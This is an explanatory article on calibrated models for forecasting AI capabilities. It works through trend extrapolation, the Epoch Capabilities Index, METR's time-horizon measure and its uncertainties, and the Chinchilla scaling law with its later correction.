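# Calibrated single models for forecasting and evaluating advanced AI

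## What is a calibrated single model?

A calibrated single model is one connected set of equations whose parameters a modeller fits or chooses so that the equations reproduce historical data. Forecasters use such models to estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, and evaluators use them to infer how capable a particular system is. The simplest are straight lines fitted to test results, while the largest simulate an AI company's research or a whole economy, year by year. Economists have used calibrated models since the early 1980s and have argued about their merits for nearly as long.

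AI companies have begun to discuss basing safety commitments on measures of this kind. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the trend in his company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a system compresses text after the first stage of its training. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each company not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a system will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which systems learn to write code and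 solve science problems. How useful such a measure is for setting limits depends on the model that connects it to the abilities people care about.

### A worked example

A model here is a set of equations that links one quantity to others. (AI researchers also call a trained AI system such as GPT-5 a "model", so "system" is the safer word for that.) A parameter is a number in the equations that the theory doesn't specify. Calibration means setting the parameters to match data. A forecast is the value that the calibrated model gives for a date or condition outside the data.

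Suppose a laboratory tests the best available AI system each January and records the system's time horizon. This is the length of task that the system completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The results below are invented.

| Date | Time horizon (minutes) | Logarithm to base 2 | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| January 2024 | 4 | 2 | 2.3 |
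| January 2025 | 16 | 4 | 3.7 |
| January 2026 | 32 | 5 | 5.1 |

The minutes curve steeply upward. Their logarithms, which go up by one with every doubling, lie close to a straight line, so the modeller writes

log₂(h) = a + b·t

where h is the time horizon in minutes and t is the number of years since January 2023. The two parameters are a and b. Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the values that minimise the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the points. For these four points it gives a = 0.9 and b = 1.4. The time horizon therefore doubles 1.4 times a year, or once every 8.6 months.

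To forecast, the modeller puts in a future date. January 2028 is t = 5, so the logarithm is 0.9 + 7 = 7.9 and the time horizon is about 239 minutes, or four hours. To evaluate a system, the modeller turns the equation round:

t = (log₂(h) − a) / b

If a new system has a time horizon of 64 minutes, the logarithm of that horizon is 6, which gives t = 3.64, or late August 2026. If its developer released it in early March 2026, it arrived nearly six months ahead of the trend. This evaluation and the forecast use the same two parameters, but the evaluation stays close to the data while the forecast extends two years beyond them, so an error in the slope would affect the forecast more.

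The vertical axis may also be uneven. Each step is a doubling of task length, but doublings need not all represent the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has an even scale, as Celsius does for temperature. Stating the result in months ahead of trend avoids part of the problem, because a month is a fixed unit, but it doesn't establish whether a straight line on this scale is the right thing to extend.

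### What AI models put into the equations

In the example, calendar time stands in for everything that companies do to improve AI systems. Many models use those inputs instead, most commonly training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude systems it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outside estimates have typically been too high. A model that takes compute as its input may therefore start from a wrong figure.

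Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. Kaplan believes it has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that methods become roughly six times as efficient each year. Modellers often multiply training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute. A system trained with 10²⁵ operations, using methods six times as efficient as those of a reference year, has an effective compute of 6 × 10²⁵ operations. But we can't tell from capability scores alone how much of a system's effective compute came from chips and how much from better methods.

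The output measure is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored. A benchmark is informative only while some systems pass and others fail. Ho and colleagues observe that most benchmarks reach their ceiling within years or even months. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research group, uses their method to estimate a single capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from many benchmarks.

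### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The line in the example gives one number for January 2028 but doesn't show how likely it is. Forecasters usually get probabilities from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which they run the model many times, each time with parameters drawn at random from assumed distributions, and count the outcomes. Suppose the forecaster assumes that the slope b is normally distributed with mean 1.4 and standard deviation 0.3, and makes every line pass through the average of the four data points. The time horizon then passes eight hours by January 2028 in about 17 percent of runs. Raising the standard deviation to 0.6 increases that share to about 32 percent, even though the data and the central line stay the same.

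The word "calibrated" has a second meaning, which applies to probabilities. A forecaster's probabilities are calibrated if the events to which she assigns 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for her other percentages. Only many forecasts with known outcomes can establish this. Calibrating a model, by contrast, means setting its parameters to match data. A model calibrated this way can reproduce the past closely and still yield probabilities that are far too confident, for instance because the modeller assumed too narrow a spread for the slope.

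### Estimation and calibration in economics

Economists also distinguish calibration from estimation. To estimate a model, an econometrician chooses parameter values by a statistical criterion, such as the smallest squared error, and reports how uncertain the values are. By that standard, the least-squares fit above is estimation. To calibrate a model, as Dawkins, Srinivasan and Whalley (2001) describe it in *Calibration*, the modeller deterministically calculates parameter values that are consistent with the data. The modeller takes some values from outside studies and sets others so that the model matches a few chosen facts. AI forecasters use "calibration" for both, and the difference is easy to miss in their papers.

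Kydland and Prescott (1994) give the classic defence of the economists' practice in *The Computational Experiment*, where they compare a model economy to a thermometer. A thermometer maker marks 0 at the mercury's level in ice water and 100 at its level in boiling water, then places the other marks using the theory that mercury expands almost linearly between those temperatures. Similarly, a modeller adjusts the model until it gives roughly the right answers to questions whose answers are known, then uses it to answer an open question.

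Kydland and Prescott asked how much the US economy would have fluctuated after the Second World War if changes in technology had been the only disturbance. They could set many of the model's parameters without elaborate statistics. Labour's average share of output over a period of years gave them one parameter of the production function, the equation that relates capital and labour to output. Household surveys of how people spend their time gave them the weight that people place on leisure. They then fed random technology shocks of realistic size into the model, and the variance of output in the model was 55 percent of the variance in the US data.

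They deliberately did not look for the parameters that fit best. When they let past leisure affect people's present satisfaction, the figure rose to nearly 70 percent, but they kept the version with the poorer fit because established theory supported it. They reason that choosing parameters to make technology explain as much of the business cycle as possible would rig the answer to the question of how much it explains. They also count one mismatch in their favour. Productivity and hours worked move almost perfectly together in the model, but their correlation in the US data is near zero. Since a later version of the model attributes only about 70 percent of fluctuations to technology, other shocks must supply the rest, and in theory those push hours and productivity in opposite directions. The argument is coherent, but it depends on the missing shocks behaving as the theory requires, and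 a model that leaves them out cannot test that.

In *The Empirical Foundations of Calibration*, Hansen and Heckman (1996) doubted that microeconomists had a ready stock of estimates for macroeconomists to use. They asked modellers to report routinely how uncertain their parameters were and how much the results changed with the specification. In *Styles of Empirical Research*, Heckman (2023) still describes calibrators as going "to the shelf for the estimates", which may not fit the model they are used in. The worry is that a parameter's meaning depends on the study that measured it. For example, the estimated response of workers to a wage change depends on whether the study allowed them to stop working altogether or only to vary their hours, and a model that makes the other assumption needs a different estimate.

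Kydland and Prescott's results give the objection some force. They list several modifications of their model that barely changed the answer, but the treatment of working hours changed it a good deal. A version in which workers enter and leave employment at no cost attributed about 90 percent of fluctuations to technology, and adding a cost lowered the figure to 70 percent. They also report a "surprising and bothersome" result from the economist Ayşe İmrohoroğlu, who built a model economy in which people hold money as a cushion against swings in income. Suppose an economist uses data from that economy to calibrate a second model, in which people hold money to make purchases. The second model matches the data but grossly understates the true cost of inflation. For such cases, Kydland and Prescott ask for stronger theory. Where plausible values of a parameter lead to very different answers,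 they ask for better measurement before anyone trusts the result.

Advocates of estimation and advocates of calibration have since come closer to agreement. Wang (2024), in lecture notes for graduate students, presents the two methods as complements. But practice has changed less. Liu and Plagborg-Møller (2023) find that researchers have mostly calibrated newer macroeconomic models to a few facts they judged important in advance, which may waste much of the information in the data.

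AI forecasters use the method without meeting the conditions that Kydland and Prescott set for it. The growth theory they relied on had been in use for decades, yet Kydland and Prescott concede that it "fails spectacularly" on questions of economic development. Equations for AI progress are based on a few years of data, and modellers fill some of the gaps with guesses. Hansen and Heckman's request that modellers report uncertainty therefore seems more urgent in AI than it was in macroeconomics.

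### Two other ways to forecast

A decomposed forecast estimates separate steps or factors and then combines them. For example, to forecast whether AI will replace an AI company's whole coding staff by 2030, someone might estimate the probability that training compute keeps growing until then (say 80 percent), that AI systems can do all the coding if it does (60 percent), and that the company hands over the work if they can (70 percent). Multiplying these gives about 34 percent. Each estimate can draw on its own evidence, from chip production to company policy, and a critic can dispute one without redoing the rest. But the method doesn't ensure that the estimates are consistent with one another or, taken together, with the historical record. The product also leaves out the chance that AI replaces the staff without further growth in compute, so the forecaster has to add that separately.

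Sensitivity-based methods measure how much the answer changes when the assumptions do. In the worked example, suppose that after January 2026 each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The fit to the four past points stays the same, and the forecast for January 2028 rises only from four hours to five. But the doublings get shorter so quickly that the time horizon becomes infinite in early 2033, when the straight line gives about 585 hours. Reporting both forecasts shows how much the result depends on the assumed trend, which neither forecast would show alone. The same approach can compare whole families of curves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several to capability data and checked how well each predicted data not used in the fit.

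Real forecasts mix all three approaches. The AI Futures Model, an integrated simulation of how AI research becomes automated, calibrates its equations to measured trends, sets several parameters by its developers' judgement, and runs Monte Carlo simulations over the whole model. The approaches differ in what the forecast mainly depends on. A calibrated single model depends on the form of its equations and their fit to history, so a critic can overturn its result by showing that the fitted trend should change. A decomposed forecast depends on judgements about each step and about how the steps affect one another. A sensitivity-based forecast can hold even if any one assumption is wrong, provided that the forecaster tried a range wide enough to include the truth.

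## How are many test results reduced to one measure of capability?

A benchmark can't distinguish between systems if it is too easy or too hard for all of them. Ho and colleagues point out that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much better. Researchers therefore have to put easy and hard tests on a common scale to track progress over several years. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the systems' scores. METR, a research non-profit, orders its tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them.

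### The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The index comes from one equation, which gives the score of an AI system on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the capability of the system, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When C equals D, x is zero and the score is 50 percent, so a benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a system gets half of it right. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are equally hard, or nearly so, the slope is steep, because a system that can answer one can answer most of them. A mixture of easy and hard questions makes the slope gentler.

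Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1.5 (all the values in this example are invented). For a system with a capability of 2.6, the equation gives σ(1.5 × 0.6) = σ(0.9), a predicted score of 71 percent. To infer capability from a score s, the modeller rearranges the equation:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

If another system scores 40 percent, the logarithm is −0.41, dividing by 1.5 gives −0.27, and the capability is 1.73.

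Suppose this weaker system also scores 30 percent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1. That score alone implies a capability of 2.15. No value of C reproduces both scores, so the modeller chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. This value is about 1.82, which gives predicted scores of 43 percent on the first benchmark and 23 percent on the second. It is closer to the 1.73 implied by the 40 percent score because that score comes from the steeper benchmark, where a small change in capability changes the score more.

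Scores near the top or bottom of a benchmark contain little information. On the steeper benchmark, a rise from 50 to 52 percent implies a capability gain of about 0.05, but a rise from 97 to 99 percent implies a gain of 0.75. A few questions with wrong answer keys could account for the second rise.

### Fitting the equation to real scores

Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so the modeller estimates them together with the capabilities. Ho and colleagues start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares routine then adjusts them all at once, with a small penalty on large parameter values. The method works because some systems take both an old benchmark and a new one, and their scores show how much harder the new one is. The modeller can then compare a system that took only the new benchmark with systems that took only the old one.

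The scores alone don't determine the scale. In the 71 percent example, the modeller could double the slope to 3 and halve the capability and difficulty to 1.3 and 1. The product would still be 0.9, so the prediction would stay the same. Adding 10 to both capability and difficulty also wouldn't change the prediction, because the equation uses only the difference between them. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, meaning that many sets of parameter values fit the data equally well. Ho and colleagues solve it by fixing one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. WinoGrande is an older test in which systems work out what a pronoun refers to. Fixing a different benchmark would have changed the numbers but not the order of the systems.

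The equation is close to one that psychologists have long used in item response theory, a set of statistical methods for tests. These methods estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty together from a record of right and wrong answers, so examiners can compare people who answered different questions. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as if it were one question, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. For example, they use one average score for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, instead of results on its about 16,000 questions. This lets them include many more benchmarks and go further back in time, but it makes the result depend on how the benchmark's designers grouped the questions. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence without changing any answers.

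The data set has 1,324 scores, for 179 systems and 38 benchmarks. A full table would have 6,802 entries, so four-fifths of it is empty, and there are only about five scores for each parameter the model estimates. The data set excludes any system with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself and took other scores from outside sources, which don't always run the systems in the same way.

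The model fits better when a benchmark has more scores. The average R² (the share of the variation in scores that the model accounts for) is 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The model appears to have been fitted to these same scores, which makes this an easier test than predicting results on a new benchmark. Ho and colleagues also think their estimates of the newest benchmarks' difficulty are too high. Most systems score close to zero on those benchmarks, and such scores hardly distinguish a hard benchmark from a nearly impossible one.

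### Reading the scores

On the original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. These numbers mean little on their own, so Ho and colleagues suggest expressing gaps in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a jump above GPT-4. For the published index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The highest score in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 is 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which puts it further ahead of GPT-5 than GPT-5 was of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

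Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The equation makes this true in the narrow sense that, on any given benchmark, each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of success, s / (1 − s), by the same factor. Lewis's doubts about uneven scales apply here too, although he accepts that a higher-scoring system is probably better. The data can't show whether equal rises are equally impressive, because the model is fitted only to benchmark scores. Epoch AI warns that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index.

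A system's score can also shift slightly after publication, even if nobody has tested it again, because Epoch AI refits the whole model as new results arrive. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any pattern over time, including a change of pace, comes from the test results rather than an assumed trend.

### One number for many skills

The equation assumes that a single number describes a system. Ho and colleagues accept that this is false, but they kept the assumption to see how well the simplest version would work. To find where it fails, they looked at the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted from its overall capability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini systems scored higher than predicted and several Claude systems scored lower. Ho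 and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

They also discuss Greg Burnham's principal-components analysis of nearly the same data. This technique looks for the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between systems. Burnham found that two were enough, one of which corresponds roughly to general capability. He named the other "Claudiness" because a high value means strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude systems. A single number leaves out this pattern, so it will tend to understate a Claude system's coding ability and overstate its vision ability.

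Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as its general index. A system with 155 overall and 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a system with 160 overall. A system gets an index for a field only if it scores between 5 and 95 percent on at least two of the field's benchmarks, because scores near 0 or 100 percent provide little information about capability.

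Using more indices doesn't help if developers train systems to do well on the benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far behind those systems are. Developers may also publish only their best results. To limit that bias, Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which report poor results as well as good ones.

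### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability in a unit that people already understand, the time a task takes a skilled person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people completing them. Choosing which of four files is a shell script takes about 3 seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Rewriting part of a program that tests trading strategies, so that it runs 30 times faster, takes 8 hours. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

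AI systems then attempt the same tasks, with software that lets them run commands and use tools, and METR records how often each succeeds. For each system it fits a logistic curve, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time in minutes, and a and b are parameters for that system. At 50 percent the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b). Take an invented system with a = 3.6 and b = 0.6. Its 50 percent time horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. On a four-hour task the right side is −1.14, which gives a 24 percent chance of success. For an 80 percent chance the task must be no longer than about 13 minutes, a fifth of the 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a gap of about the same size in their real data.

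METR uses the same sigmoid as the Epoch index, but with human time in place of estimated difficulty. Kwa and colleagues describe their method as an inversion of item response theory, in which an examiner infers a question's difficulty from the answers. METR instead measures how long each task takes humans first and uses that time as the difficulty. The scale is in minutes, so METR doesn't need a reference benchmark to set it. But METR needs a human time for every task, so it can't simply add scores that other people have published.

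A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its estimates, explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The system also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across METR's data. When a system attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if the curve were right and each attempt were independent. Something other than length must explain much of why a system can do one task and not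 another.

In the 2025 paper, the best system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the longest time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the estimates using a larger set of tasks.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
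| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates for systems released before 2023. The trend for systems released since then became steeper. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent to 214 minutes. METR also moved to different testing software, but attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random noise. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The doubling time therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes, and the ordinary uncertainty of a fitted line doesn't fully account for that choice.

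### When the tasks run out

Locating the 50 percent point requires tasks that the system passes and tasks that it fails. Once a system passes nearly everything, a few failures determine where the curve falls, and curves with very different midpoints fit almost equally well. Adding longer tasks made METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 more precise. In version 1.0, the model's time horizon was 289 minutes, or about 4 hours and 50 minutes (quoted in AXRP's *47*, 2026), and the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval was 4.4 times that estimate. In version 1.1, which had twice as many long tasks, the estimate was 320 minutes and the upper end was 2.3 times the estimate.

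The improvement lasted for one generation of systems. Two and a half months after Opus 4.5, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, although she works at METR. The set has few very long tasks, and METR had estimated rather than measured most of their human times. The interval spans a factor of 12, or more than three and a half doublings, which is almost 16 months of progress at version 1.1's pace since 2023. A forecaster could hardly tell from this estimate whether Opus 4.6 was on trend or far ahead of it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

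METR responded in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new evidence on the abilities that matter for automating AI research, and its full title adds that these are getting harder to measure. It supplements the time horizon with a new index, the MCI, which has its own modelling method. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR also added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Longer tasks are the direct way to narrow wide intervals, because strong systems can fail at them. But the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so part of the uncertainty moves from the curve to those times.

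Some of the new tasks require judgement, and a program can't check the answers. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, the systems rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Capabilities kept rising exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative evaluations, said that the weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him. These results matter for any model that treats the time horizon as a measure of research ability, because research includes choosing what to study, which is hard to score automatically.

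### How realistic are the tasks?

Forecasters rely heavily on METR's graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, which built the AI Futures Model, as calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But the tasks behind the graph are tidier than most work. Each has clear instructions and an automatic scoring rule, and none requires knowing a project's history or consulting a colleague.

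Kwa and colleagues tested whether this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 factors of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. Among tasks of equal length, AI systems did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This suggests that clean tasks inflate the level of the time horizon more than its growth. The comparison covers only METR's tasks, though, and the researchers accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the tasks needed to automate a software engineer's job.

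They also took some real jobs from METR's own software projects and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems' results on these jobs were consistent with their time horizons on the main tasks when task length was measured by the contractors' times. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. An experienced employee on a familiar project would finish the same task much faster.

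METR also reports that AI performance falls substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with time horizons of very different lengths, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Given these limits, the measure still works as a description of well-specified technical tasks, but an eight-hour time horizon does not mean that a system can take over a person's working day.

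For some kinds of work, the time a task takes people may be a poor guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR had found the same problem with tasks that involve understanding video. When a system's chance of success hardly depends on human time, the fitted curve is nearly flat, and the point where it crosses 50 percent means little.

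### How reliable are the human times?

Within METR's software tasks, human time predicts AI success well overall, but unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve whose shape is determined by the data. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did, on all 12 of their measures. METR's tasks go up to about 30 hours, and the relation might flatten or steepen again beyond that.

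The human completion times are another source of error. For 29 percent of the tasks in version 1.1, METR had no valid measured time and used an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals for time horizons by 14 percent. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, although only 286 of 558 attempts on the largest group of tasks in the 2025 paper succeeded. People who fail would probably have needed longer, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, time horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent.

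METR thinks its times are, if anything, too long, because its testers lack the context a professional has at work. Adding that context would shorten the times to those of an insider, whereas including failures lengthens them and gives a better estimate for an outsider. A forecaster who wants to know when AI can replace a company's own engineers needs the insider's time.

Such errors affect the trend much less. If every human time were too short by the same factor, every time horizon would be too short by that factor, and the trend line on a logarithmic scale would be lower but have the same slope. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, long tasks would look shorter than they are and recent progress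 would look too slow. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this and asked METR for it.

### Converting one measure into the other

Ho and colleagues checked whether the two measures agree. They took the systems for which METR had a time horizon, chose about 60 percent of them at random, and fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon. On the remaining systems R² was 0.85. The resulting formula, with the time horizon in minutes, is

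time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Both measures rise from year to year, so some correlation would appear even if they had little else in common. Scores on single benchmarks rise too, so comparing the combined score with them is more informative. For the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten systems. The combined score therefore predicts the time horizon better than a typical benchmark does.

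Putting published capabilities into the formula shows how close the agreement is for particular systems. All the time horizons below are in minutes.

| System | Capability (Ho and colleagues) | Time horizon from the formula | METR, version 1.0 | METR, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 | 101 |
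| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

The formula gives roughly the right length for the OpenAI systems but is too low for both Claude systems, by at least half for Claude Opus 4. Two cases are weak evidence, and the test settings may have differed. Still, Burnham's second dimension would explain this error, because METR's tasks are mostly software, and Claude systems do better at software than their general capability predicts.

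Under the formula, the time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 5 points on the published index. Epoch AI gives the same figure as of the index's launch. Forecasters can use this conversion to express an index score in hours and to estimate time horizons for systems that METR hasn't tested or can't measure reliably. For example, Claude Fable 5.2's 24-point lead over GPT-5 would be nearly five doublings, which would raise GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes to about 100 hours. METR's version 1.1 tasks can't confirm such a figure, and the formula may not hold that far because it was fitted to systems with time horizons of minutes to a few hours.

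*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons converted this way with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At 80 percent success, the converted time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the converted figures dramatically overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. A gap of that size is within the range METR expects between different kinds of work, so it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly. Some of the gap may also come from conversion error, which Naam's ratios can't separate from the difference between tidy tasks and real ones. But forecasters still have good reason not to use a converted time horizon in a model of AI research as though it described the work of an AI company's staff.

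## How well does a scaling law predict a system before it is trained?

Researchers can measure an index score or a time horizon only after a system exists. A company planning a large training run wants a forecast beforehand, because the run is expensive and the company will usually do it only once. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to small training runs, that gives the expected result of a larger one. Researchers can forecast pretraining loss better than any other result.

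In pretraining, a system learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The value of −ln(p) is 0.69 for a probability of 50 percent and 2.30 for 10 percent, so better predictions give a lower loss. At a loss of 2 nats, the system typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 percent.

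### The loss equation

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the AI system, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. Parameters are the numbers inside the system that training adjusts. The equation also has five adjustable numbers, E, A, B, α and β, called constants here to distinguish them from the system's parameters. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The second term is the extra loss due to the system's limited size, and the third is the extra loss due to limited training.

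To find the constants, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 systems, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and several hundred billion tokens. They varied size and data separately so that they could estimate the second and third terms separately. They then used a search routine to adjust the five constants and bring the predicted losses as close as possible to the observed ones. This method gave large errors less weight than least squares would, which kept a few unusual runs from distorting the curve.

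Once the constants are known, predicting the loss of a large run takes only the model's size and its number of training tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives corrected constants: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table applies them to Gopher and Chinchilla, which had roughly the same training compute.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
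|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| A/N^α | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| B/D^β | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla performs better than Gopher despite being a quarter of its size, because Gopher's short training hurts its performance more than its larger size helps.

About 92 percent of Chinchilla's predicted loss is E, which no amount of compute removes. Percentage errors in loss therefore make the predictions look more accurate than they are. A 1 percent error in Chinchilla's loss is 0.02 nats, which is an eighth of the part that scaling can change and most of the predicted gap between the two systems.

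### The Chinchilla test and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a compute budget between size and data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute make the system 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best division in three ways, the third using the loss equation, and concluded that size and data should grow about equally. They trained Chinchilla to test this. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0 percent, and did better on nearly every other evaluation. This confirmed that Chinchilla would be better than Gopher, which is a less demanding test than predicting a loss to within some margin. They also had only these two comparable runs at large scale.

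Besiroglu and colleagues later tried to reproduce the third estimate. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. The constants in the 2022 paper fitted those runs badly, partly because the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The search routine had also stopped too early because the original team averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them, which one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. Early stopping also explained why the paper's confidence intervals were implausibly narrow, since intervals that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs.

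The faulty constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team had trained Chinchilla with 20, in line with its other two estimates. The corrected constants give about 20, which agrees with those estimates and leaves the main recommendation unchanged.

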